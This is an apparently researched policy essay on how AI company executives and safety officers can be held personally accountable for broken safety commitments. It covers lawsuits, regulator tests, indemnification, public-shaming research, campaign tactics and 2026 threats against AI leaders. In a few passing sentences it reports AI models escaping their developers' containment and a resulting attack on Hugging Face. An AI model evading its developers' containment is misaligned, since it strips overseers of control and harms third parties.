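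Individuals other than Altman are also at risk in these cases. The Adams estate also sued twenty unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. The *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson, the law firm representing Adam Raine's parents, lists ten "John Doe" employees and ten "John Doe" investors. A company that conceals who made a decision can therefore leave its junior staff wondering whether a claimant will eventually name them.

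### Does it help executives if nobody is named?

A safety framework that doesn't name who makes decisions does protect executives, but mainly from claims that depend on what a particular person knew or did. Take again the developer that skips a promised bioweapons test. If its framework requires the chief executive to read a safety report before approving each release, the claimant can ask for the report. If the report records that nobody ran the test, the chief executive's approval is strong evidence of both participation and knowledge.

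If the framework mentions only "internal governance structures", the claimant may find that several people each assumed someone else had checked. To win damages for negligence, the claimant must show whose carelessness caused the harm, and may be unable to prove this against any of them.

The FTC could get an order against the chief executive more easily than it could get money. The chief executive had authority to control the release, whether or not this was written down, and the FTC would not have to prove that the chief executive knew about the missing test. If the FTC seeks money, ignorance is a defence unless the chief executive suspected a problem and arranged not to hear about it. Under *Frances T.*, a claimant who suffered physical injury could also argue that the chief executive should have known of the danger and failed to deal with it.

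The protection is probably strongest for executives just below the chief executive. A head of product who pushed for an early release may never appear in any formal record, and a regulator has less reason to presume that they were in control. At xAI, whose framework names no decision-maker, a claimant would naturally start with Elon Musk, who controls the company through SpaceX, and would find it much harder to identify anyone else.

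A clear record of decisions can protect a careful executive. If it shows that the chief executive asked for the test results, received them and followed the safety team's advice, a claimant will struggle to prove recklessness, even if the advice was wrong.

### Blame without power

A safety officer may be exposed to personal liability even without the power to stop a release. Under the FTC's test, someone who can only make recommendations probably lacks authority to control the decision. But safety officers tend to know more than anyone else about what went wrong, and they often write the statements that turn out to be false. The SEC followed this pattern in the SolarWinds case when it charged the security chief and not the chief executive.

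The best-known example is the conviction of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief. In November 2016 he testified to the FTC about an earlier breach at Uber. Ten days later he learned that hackers had stolen data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC. A new chief executive disclosed the theft a year later and fired Sullivan.

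In October 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony in his handling of a 2016 data breach. Prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Prosecutors never charged Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time of the breach, although he had known about it and about the payment to the hackers.

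Sullivan's crime was hiding the breach, not failing to prevent it, so his case does not mean that a safety officer can go to prison because a safeguard failed. But the FTC is now investigating security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and an employee who concealed another escaped agent from the FTC could face the same charge. Loose wording in a safety framework would not be a defence, because the charge does not depend on what the company had promised.

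The obvious precaution for a safety officer is to record objections in writing and make sure they reach someone who can act on them. A company that wants the officer to do more than absorb blame would also have to give them a veto, or at least direct access to the board.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime in 2016 to prevent this at banks, and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms.

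A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start the job. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and a bank must keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, with no gaps. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The regulator has to prove that failure. Parliament had originally required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped that requirement before the regime began.

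Applied to AI, such a regime would require a developer to tell a regulator who is responsible for testing dangerous capabilities, who secures the test environments and who approves a release. Nobody could then explain a missing test by referring to governance structures. The responsible manager could still argue about what "acceptable" risk means, but would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to assess it.

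Regulators have punished few people under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer at the bank TSB, is closer to AI safety. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked up to 1.9 million people out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 one of them fined Abarca £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the main supplier was ready.

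Abarca's case shows that a regulator can hold a manager accountable for inadequate technical preparation without proving dishonesty. But the regulators did not fine TSB's chief executive, so the technical specialist can take the blame even when a firm has formally assigned responsibilities.

The evidence that the regime improves behaviour is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that the regime was improving how individuals behaved. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey could not show what would have happened without the regime. The regime may well have changed behaviour mostly by making managers ask what they were responsible for, which would explain how it could work with so few fines. It is also expensive to run, and in 2025 the government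 proposed to reduce the burden on firms substantially.

Copying it would be difficult in the United States, where no regulator approves AI executives. An easier version would require developers to name a responsible executive for each part of their framework and give that person the power to stop work. This would help most with the FTC's test and with negligence claims, because the company could no longer dispute who had control.

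### Who pays?

An executive who loses a case often pays nothing because the company reimburses them, which is called indemnification. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, lets a company cover an officer's legal costs, settlements, fines and damages in a case brought by an outsider. The officer must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that they were serving the company's interests, or at least not harming them. The company can also pay legal bills as they arrive, but the officer must agree to repay the money if they turn out not to qualify for indemnification.

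Under Florida's consumer law, a violation can be wilful if an executive should have known better, so an executive can commit one through carelessness while acting in good faith. OpenAI could therefore probably reimburse Altman for a penalty under that law unless the court found that he had deliberately deceived people. Directors without a personal interest in the case, or independent lawyers, would normally decide whether he had acted in good faith.

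Insurance has tighter limits. California forbids insurers to pay penalties or restitution in a UCL case brought by the attorney general, so if Bonta added an executive to his lawsuit, only the company could cover those amounts for the executive. Neither California nor Florida lets insurance pay punitive damages for a person's own misconduct, and Uthmeier has reserved the right to seek such damages from Altman.

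Lawmakers can bar companies from paying their executives' fines. British financial firms, for example, may not pay or insure against a fine that the Financial Conduct Authority imposes on one of their managers. An order about future conduct is even harder to shift to the company. Drizly's parent company could have paid any fine for Rellas, but it cannot carry out his duty to run a security programme at his next company.

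## Does public criticism change what AI companies do?

Public criticism has changed what AI companies do in a few cases, mainly when critics could point to something specific and the company needed the goodwill of the people listening. The evidence is stronger in other industries, where publicity has substantially cut safety and pollution violations. But in those cases an inspector or monitor had usually established that a company was breaking a rule, and critics of AI developers rarely have such a finding to cite.

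### Who can make a broken promise expensive?

Customers can switch to a rival, but first they have to know that the developer broke its promise and that the rival did better. They won't learn either from using the product, because a chatbot gives the same answers whether or not its developer skipped a bioweapons test. Large business customers can at least ask for documents before they sign a contract.

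Staff are much better placed than outsiders to press a company to keep its safety commitments. Some of them know whether a test took place, and experienced AI researchers are hard to replace, so the company has reason to take a threat to leave seriously. Job candidates have only public information, including whatever former employees are free to say about the company.

Investors need a reason to think a broken promise will cost the company money, perhaps through a lawsuit or a lost contract. If they think skipping a test only gets the product out sooner, they may approve. Legislators need an example they can explain to colleagues and voters, even if the evidence wouldn't stand up in court. They can then make the promise a legal requirement.

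A vague safety framework makes public criticism harder because critics can't state the charge briefly. A charge such as "Google published its safety report 22 days late" is easy to understand, and anyone can check the dates. But without the test results, it means little to say that "OpenAI did not sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm", and OpenAI can reply that in its own judgement it did. If the framework also doesn't say who approves releases, journalists don't know whom to ask about the decision.

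### Evidence from workplace safety and pollution

The best study of publicity as a sanction is the economist Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began sending press releases to local newspapers and the trade press about employers whose penalties exceeded $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

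Employers just above the cutoff were much like those just below it, and OSHA had not made the cutoff public, so employers could not aim to stay under it. Johnson could therefore compare later violations at workplaces near the two groups. In a draft of the paper, Johnson (2017) found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces in the same sector and within five kilometres of an employer just above the cutoff than at those near an employer just below it. OSHA did not publicise every case above the cutoff. Crossing it raised the chance of a press release by 26 percentage points, so the effect of an actual press release was about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection (0.45 divided by 0.26), a fall of 73% from the comparison group's average of 2.4.

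Serious accidents fell too. In the published paper, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The draft estimate was 40 or more, so the figure depends heavily on the method, but either would be a large effect for one press release.

The cases without improvement are just as useful for thinking about AI. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, however close they were. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that workplaces in areas with weak unions did not improve either. Johnson interprets this to mean that employers feared what their workers would do with the information. The effect on the employer OSHA had named was harder to measure, and he calls that result only suggestive.

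In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised experiment on Chinese factories whose emissions the government measures every hour. When factories broke pollution limits, volunteers complained about some of them publicly on the social media site Weibo and about others privately to the regulator or the company. Public complaints cut later violations by more than 60%, while private complaints with much the same wording cut them by about 25%. Adding ten likes and shares to a post made the regulator nearly 65% more likely to inspect the factory. The public pressure seems to have worked largely by getting officials to enforce the limits.

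Even simple publicity can help. *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?* examines an Ohio programme that made facilities put up signs where they discharged into water. Violations fell by about a third.

Research on activist campaigns is mixed. The economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse found that campaigns against sweatshops in Indonesia in the 1990s led to large wage rises at the targeted factories, though some smaller plants became more likely to close. But when Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan studied the pressure on companies to leave apartheid South Africa, they found little effect on share prices. This weakens the case for expecting investors to punish an AI developer that breaks its safety commitments.

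These findings probably overstate what criticism can do in AI. OSHA publicised violations that its own inspectors had found, and the Chinese volunteers had hourly readings to cite, whereas critics of AI developers are often still arguing about whether there was a violation. However, AI researchers have considerable bargaining power even without unions, so pressure through staff may work unusually well.

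### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer tested a model. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the company had promised to assess risks before deployment and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in those assessments. On 3 April a Google product head, Tulsee Doshi, said there was no card because the release was "experimental". By then Google had offered the model to all its free users, according to TIME.

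*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) made the apparent violation widely known on 9 April. Google published a short model card a week later, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one on 28 April. The fuller version mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

On 29 August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, signed by 63 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies. The group asked Google DeepMind, where Hassabis is chief executive, to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the outside testers for each model.

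*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, accuses the company of breaking only "the spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, since Google said it had run tests in time. It accuses Google of "explicitly" breaking its promise to explain governments' role, because reporters had asked and Google had not answered. The second accusation is stronger because the promise was more definite.

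Google denied breaking any commitment and said its models undergo "rigorous safety checks" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But it also told TIME what it had withheld in April, that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute and with outside testers including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute received the model only after the public release. The lawmakers' letter is the most likely reason for Google's disclosure.

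Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3, in November 2025. It had published a safety report by launch day, when The Stack linked to it in a story. The launch post, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, named the same three testing firms and said the UK institute had received early access. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) was less specific, often referring to "third party evaluator(s)" without identifying who had run which test.

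The criticism may well have contributed to this, but Google had other reasons to improve. The EU's duties for model developers had applied since August, and SB 53 would soon require a report with every new model. Google was also working more closely with the UK institute, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced an expanded partnership with it in December. The improvement was also incomplete, as the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026), from February 2026, gave only a brief summary of the tests for severe risks.

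### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest case of publicity changing a company's conduct concerns employment terms rather than a safety framework. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a secret agreement never to criticise the company. One former employee, Jacob Hilton, said he had signed only to keep his equity, while the safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had given his up to stay free to speak (Fortune, 2024).

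Vox revealed OpenAI's exit terms on 17 May. Sam Altman apologised the next day, writing that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. On 22 May Vox published documents that made it hard to believe he had not known. The chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign within 60 days or lose their equity, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents that gave the company the power to take it.

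OpenAI gave way on 23 May, six days after the first article, telling former employees that it would not cancel their equity. CNBC reports that it also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes an exception where the promise not to criticise was "mutual". Vox pointed out that OpenAI had not committed to letting its critics take part in future share sales, the main way to turn a private company's shares into money.

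Kwon said his team had noticed the problem about a month before the story broke, so OpenAI might have fixed it anyway. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the provision dated from 2019 and the company had been pressing departing employees to sign that spring. OpenAI was also under unusual strain that week because it had just disbanded its Superalignment team and the actress Scarlett Johansson was accusing it of imitating her voice.

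This criticism was very effective because the documents were too precise for OpenAI to say that readers had misunderstood them, and because they threatened its own staff, some of whom were already protesting in public. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had resigned, called for better accountability, transparency and "policy enforcement". The result resembles what Johnson found in workplaces with strong unions.

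Former employees have supplied much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's internal decisions. They can speak more freely if they do not stand to lose their savings, and that freedom matters for later disputes over safety promises.

### A complaint in February, a safeguard in August

In February 2026, OpenAI rejected the Midas Project's complaint that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked misalignment safeguards, and did not change the disputed wording. But by August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was monitoring every agentic use of its next model, Astra, and asking California for a stricter law.

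The February complaint concerned much the same kind of protection, so the critics seem to have foreseen the need for it. But the attack, the attorneys general's letter and the evidence that Astra might be Critical gave OpenAI stronger reasons to add monitoring than a watchdog's reading of an ambiguous sentence did. The earlier criticism may have helped people inside OpenAI who wanted better monitoring, but there is no public evidence of that.

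The harm to Hugging Face was also easy for anyone to understand. Johnson notes in his draft that BP's fuel sales and margins fell after its 2010 oil spill. People seem to react much more strongly to a visible accident than to a missing precaution, which is unfortunate because safety frameworks are meant to prevent accidents.

### When companies carry on regardless

Other companies have faced criticism and changed little. According to Nolan, Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro and drew similar complaints. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". Four leading developers have weakened or dropped their promises to pause, even though doing so was bound to bring bad publicity.

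xAI has been especially hard to shift. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Public criticism may have hurried along its overdue framework the next month, but the version it adopted in 2026 is vaguer than the one it replaced.

Companies often respond to criticism by interpreting their commitments narrowly. Google argued that an "experimental" model did not yet need a report. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not "frontier" and, in another case, that a safeguard applied only to models with long-range autonomy. Some of these arguments may be right, since a smaller or older model does not necessarily need a full report. But they turn a simple accusation into a dispute over definitions, which most customers and legislators will not follow. PauseAI's request for a clear definition of "deployment" was therefore sensible.

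Critics also choose their targets unevenly. TIME reports that OpenAI released its safety report on Deep Research 22 days after the tool's launch, as late as Google's first model card. PauseAI's UK director, Joseph Miller, said the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London. A small group has to choose its targets somehow, but rivals have less to fear from criticism that depends on office location than from OSHA's fixed cutoff.

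The threat behind the letter was also fairly weak. Peter Kyle, later Britain's technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading developers to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation. Google could disappoint 63 parliamentarians with little risk that they would soon pass a law.

### Subpoenas to the critics

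A company can also make criticizing it burdensome. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August 2025 OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered them to Calvin's home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. In an account quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says the company demanded all his private communications about SB 53, a bill Encode was campaigning for at the time. He waited until the governor had signed the bill to speak publicly about the subpoenas, because he did not want to distract from it.

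Kwon replied that OpenAI was gathering evidence for its lawsuit with Elon Musk, The Decoder reports. He said Encode had taken Musk's side early on, that OpenAI wanted to know about possible conflicts of interest, and that using a sheriff was standard procedure. A company in a lawsuit is entitled to ask who funds its opponents' allies, but it is hard to see why OpenAI needed a campaigner's private messages about a state transparency bill, which had little to do with Musk's claims.

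Tyler Johnston's Midas Project received a nearly identical subpoena from OpenAI, which covered its communications with journalists and lawmakers. Johnston said the group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. He also said insurers had since refused to cover it because of news reports about the dispute. Being unable to get insurance could harm a small organisation more than the subpoena itself, whatever OpenAI intended.

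The demands did not silence either group, and in 2026 both accused OpenAI of breaking its safety promises. The demands may have had a greater effect on people who decided not to speak, or on donors who decided not to fund a new watchdog, but nobody can count these people. The episode also brought OpenAI more bad publicity, which may discourage other companies from copying the tactic.

### Does shaming punish the companies that publish most?

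Critics can only criticise conduct they know about. The Midas Project based its case over GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's own system card. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures to contain their models, investigators and journalists turned their attention to those two companies. A rival that had disclosed nothing might conclude that it was safer to stay silent.

The objection that public criticism discourages disclosure is strong when critics search long safety reports for embarrassing admissions and ignore companies that publish nothing. It is weaker when they criticize companies for withholding information. Google drew complaints because it had not published a report, and it could end them by publishing one. Similarly, the AI Safety Index ranked Anthropic first and gave xAI a failing grade, although Anthropic publishes far more for critics to examine.

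When critics rely on what an AI company discloses about itself, its lawyers will usually be right to advise it to publish less. OSHA avoided this problem because its inspectors found the violations themselves, so an employer could not escape publicity by keeping quiet. AI critics have no inspectors, but they can reduce the incentive to stay silent by asking every developer the same questions and publishing the refusals alongside the answers. They can also treat a company more gently when it reports its own failure than when the failure is leaked.

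## Should campaigns name executives or companies?

Campaigns should usually accuse the company of breaking a safety promise and ask a named executive to put it right. Outsiders can often prove what a company did, but they seldom know who made the decision. A personal accusation is fair when evidence ties someone to the decision, but accusing a person brings more risk of a libel suit, and possibly of harassment.

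### Whom campaigners have addressed

*The OpenAI Files* (2025) is one of the most personal campaigns so far. Two watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled it from published reporting, documents and former employees' accounts. One of its four headings is "CEO Integrity". It quotes OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, as saying that he doesn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

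In the press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the director of The Tech Oversight Project accused Altman of repeatedly lying to board members and refusing to invest in product safety. A law firm that OpenAI's board had hired concluded in March 2024 that his conduct did not require his removal. The two groups' main demands concern OpenAI's structure. They want the company to keep its cap on investors' profits, put its mission first and accept stronger oversight.

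The parliamentarians' letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro is similarly split between the executive and the company. PauseAI addressed it to "Sir Demis" as chief executive, wrote of "when you released" the model, and reminded him of his own prediction that AGI may arrive within five years. But it addressed all three demands to Google DeepMind. Another PauseAI page, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, makes the same allegation against the company alone.

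Other campaigners have asked executives for personal commitments. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. According to Dazed, his one demand was that Hassabis publicly agree to halt frontier development if the other major developers did the same. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to this, according to Stop The AI Race (2026). That group, which marched through San Francisco in March, asked Amodei, Altman and Musk: "would you pause if every other major AI company in the world pauses?"

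That is a sensible question to put to a person, because a chief executive can answer it in an interview without rewriting any policy. Its precision also helps with recruiting. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a second march in July because the demand was so precise, and says he would have skipped one about "AI BAD" (Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). But an executive risks little by saying yes, since the condition may never be met.

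Some campaigns target only the company. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The AI Safety Index likewise grades companies rather than their leaders.

### The problem of many hands

When a large organisation causes harm, so many people have contributed that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*.

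A developer might skip a promised bioweapons test because an evaluator ran out of time, a product manager kept the launch date, and the chief executive assumed that somebody had checked. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a "responsibility void", where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where each person is responsible for a different part of it. A campaigner who says "the chief executive skipped the test" is wrong in either case, but if responsibility is fragmented, the chief executive can still be held responsible for approving the release without asking about the test.

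Thompson thinks critics give up on individuals too early. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he says a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He then rejects several familiar excuses:

- "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excused one person, it would excuse every possible replacement too, and nobody would be responsible.
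- "I didn't know." An executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake. It is enough that they should have known such mistakes were likely, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly.
- "I had no choice." Usually the person did have a choice, but all the options were unpleasant.

The second point matters most for AI companies. A chief executive who moves a launch to an earlier date and shortens testing should expect somebody to cut a corner, even if they never learn which one.

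Thompson also accepts that the harm may be far greater than the combined faults of the individuals who contributed to it. He therefore assigns some of the responsibility to the people who could have fixed a defective organisation but did not. He also wants specific people to have the job of watching for such defects, with enough independence and inside knowledge to do it.

### The case for naming people

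If a campaign accuses only "OpenAI" or "Google", everyone who works there can assume that the criticism is about somebody else, and the company can send a spokesperson to answer it. A named executive cannot assume this, and may have to answer questions from friends, staff and the next interviewer.

People suffer personally when a credible source identifies them as responsible. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin followed 2,206 people whom US authorities had held responsible for financial misreporting between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement process, 93% had lost their jobs. Hemang Desai, Chris Hogan and Michael Wilkins studied 146 companies that had to correct their published accounts. Within two years, 60% of them had lost at least one top manager, compared with 35% of similar companies.

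These figures probably overstate what a campaign can do to an AI executive. In the larger study, regulators or prosecutors had investigated and named the culprits, and in the other, the companies had admitted that their accounts were wrong. A watchdog with an arguable reading of a safety framework has no such official finding or admission. The figures still suggest that executives have good reason to care about a well-supported personal charge.

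The best argument for naming AI executives is that a few of them make the decisions. OpenAI's framework gives the final say on deployment to the chief executive or a delegate, and Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed the new position within nine hours. It is reasonable for campaigns to name four men who can change an industry's public position in a day.

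There is no public evidence that the protests changed anyone's mind, though the marchers had been asking for something close to this for a year. Isaac reports that an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety a few days earlier, and the summer's hacking incidents had given the companies their own reasons to act.

Florida made a similar choice when it sued Altman as well as OpenAI. But Florida has a legal power that campaign groups normally lack, which is to demand documents that could support its accusations.

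### How people assign blame

Experiments suggest that the public will readily blame an executive who knew about a danger. The philosopher Joshua Knobe told 78 people in a New York park one of two stories about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme. In one, the chairman hears beforehand that the programme will harm the environment; in the other, that it will help. In both, he says he doesn't care about the environmental effect. Of the people who heard about the harm, 82% said he had caused it intentionally, while only 23% of the others said he had helped intentionally.

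Proof that an executive had heard about the danger is therefore very useful to a campaigner. But Knobe told his participants what the chairman knew, whereas outsiders usually don't know what an executive knew about an AI release.

People who delegate a decision can shift the blame for it to whoever makes it. The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher ran a game in which one player could either give all four players five points each or give himself and a partner nine each and the other two one each. He could also let the partner choose. When the partner chose the unfair split, the two who lost out punished mainly the partner, although the first player had handed over the choice and gained just as much from it. A chief executive who lets someone else decide on a risky release might escape criticism in the same way.

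People also punish more harshly when there is a particular culprit. Deborah Small and George Loewenstein found this in a game where players could punish someone who had been selfish. Players punished more harshly if that person had already been singled out, even though they learned nothing about who it was. This helps campaigners who want attention, but it's also a reason for care, because naming someone can make an audience angrier without giving it more evidence.

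A leader may attract blame just for representing the organisation. Yuriko Zemba, Maia Young and Michael Morris compared how people in Japan and the United States reacted to organisational accidents. Japanese participants were more inclined than Americans to blame a leader who had not caused the accident, as a stand-in for the group. So a company's silence about who made a decision might protect its chief executive less in some countries than in others.

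These findings apply only roughly to AI. The participants judged short stories or played for small sums, and they generally knew who had done what. The experiments also measured blame but not whether the person blamed behaved better afterwards.

### Scapegoats and structures

A company can fire a scapegoat and carry on as before. Warren Boeker, who studied 67 semiconductor companies over 22 years, found that powerful chief executives tended to keep their jobs after poor results while the managers below them lost theirs. AI founders are often powerful in this sense. If a campaign demands that "someone" be held responsible for a broken promise, the company could easily fire its head of safety and keep the founder who overruled them.

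Removing the chief executive does not necessarily fix the problem either, because the habits and incentives behind a failure can remain after the executive leaves. Boeing dismissed Dennis Muilenburg in 2019 after the two 737 MAX crashes, and four years later workers left the bolts out of the panel that blew off in flight. At Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts that customers had not requested. The bank's chief executive left in 2016 and his successor in 2019, but the Federal Reserve kept a cap on the bank's growth until 2025 because it was not satisfied with the bank's risk management. These are only two cases, and both companies might have done worse under their old leaders.

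Research on whether replacing a chief executive restores trust is mostly about investors. Gomulya and Boeker found that investors, analysts and the press reacted better to a new chief executive after an accounting scandal if the successor had relevant experience or an elite education. Farber studied 87 companies that had committed accounting fraud. Three years later, the companies had improved their boards to about the standard of similar companies, but analysts and large investors had not returned in greater numbers. Investors care about profits and honest accounts, so neither study is much evidence of whether the public would trust a developer's safety testing again.

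The closest test in AI of a campaign to remove an executive came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. A campaign to remove a founder therefore needs the staff's support, and if it fails, the founder may end up stronger.

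Demanding a structural change is less satisfying than naming an executive, but often more useful. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, investigators found that workers on the rig had not known who was in charge when it exploded. The government agency that policed drilling had also promoted it, and the government later split the agency into three. Thompson concludes that conflicting tasks should go to different people. Campaigners could likewise ask Anthropic to stop having one officer both interpret its safety policy and approve decisions under it. That demand would make sense even if the officer had done nothing wrong.

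### When the person becomes the story

The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks chose not to blame individuals. One of its chairs later said that if the report had criticised Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, "that's all the New York Times would have written about". AI campaigners face the same problem. A story about whether Altman is trustworthy makes a better headline than one about whether a safety committee can see unredacted test results, and readers who like him may stop paying attention.

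But Thompson thinks the commission's caution left nobody able to tell which jobs to redesign. The commission blamed part of the failure on a lack of imagination and wrote that information "was not shared", without saying who should have shared it. Thompson thinks reformers need to know who made which decision, though they don't always have to publish the names. AI campaigners could ask a company for that information, or ask an auditor to obtain it, and leave the names out of their press releases.

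Some people also get blamed for decisions they didn't make. Tulsee Doshi is the easiest person to quote on the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro model card because she gave Google's reason for it, but that doesn't mean she made the decision. Safety staff who cannot stop a release also risk being blamed for it.

### Defamation

An individual may find it easier than a company to sue over a false accusation, depending on the country. In the United States, a public figure has to prove that the speaker knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Altman and Musk are plainly public figures, but a little-known evaluation manager may count as a private person, who generally has to prove only that the speaker was careless. Campaigns can therefore take on more legal risk by naming a little-known employee than by naming a famous executive.

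English law is harder on campaigners, because a defendant who relies on truth has to prove it. But since a 2013 reform, a company that trades for profit has had to show that the statement caused it serious financial loss, or was likely to, whereas a person only has to show serious harm to their reputation. PauseAI's UK branch therefore took less legal risk by alleging that Google DeepMind had broken its commitments than it would have by alleging that Hassabis had lied about them.

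Using a job title instead of a name does not remove the risk. If only one person holds the post, "Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer concealed the results" identifies that person as clearly as a name would. Campaigners have defences for honest opinions and, in England, for reasonable publication in the public interest, but a small group may run out of money before a court considers them. The Midas Project would be especially vulnerable if, as it says, insurers will not cover it.

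### Threats and violence in 2026

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, injuring nobody. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the suspect, a 20-year-old man, allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. A second attack on the home that weekend involved gunfire. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the authorities have said hatred of AI motivated the first attack.

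Prosecutors charged the suspect in the first attack with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that police found a document advocating the killing of AI chief executives and investors. At a hearing in July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about the suspect's mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

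The threats have gone beyond famous executives. Five days after the firebombing, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. He said he wanted to warn someone, and the encounter ended without violence or an arrest. Ellis and colleagues also describe an online threat against the children of Anthropic employees. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired into the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre.

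Campaign groups condemned the attack on Altman. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server over two years but had never held a role, joined a campaign or attended an event. Its moderators had once warned him over an ambiguous message. Stop AI, a separate group that uses civil disobedience, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting when the group told him it would. The Future of Life Institute called the attack "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

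In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers reported to police that a co-founder of the group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI says it removed him that year and is committed to nonviolence.

The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that predictions of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping violent extremists together with people who want regulation. He said ignoring those people's concerns could cause resentment. Both arguments are plausible, and there have been too few incidents to tell which matters more.

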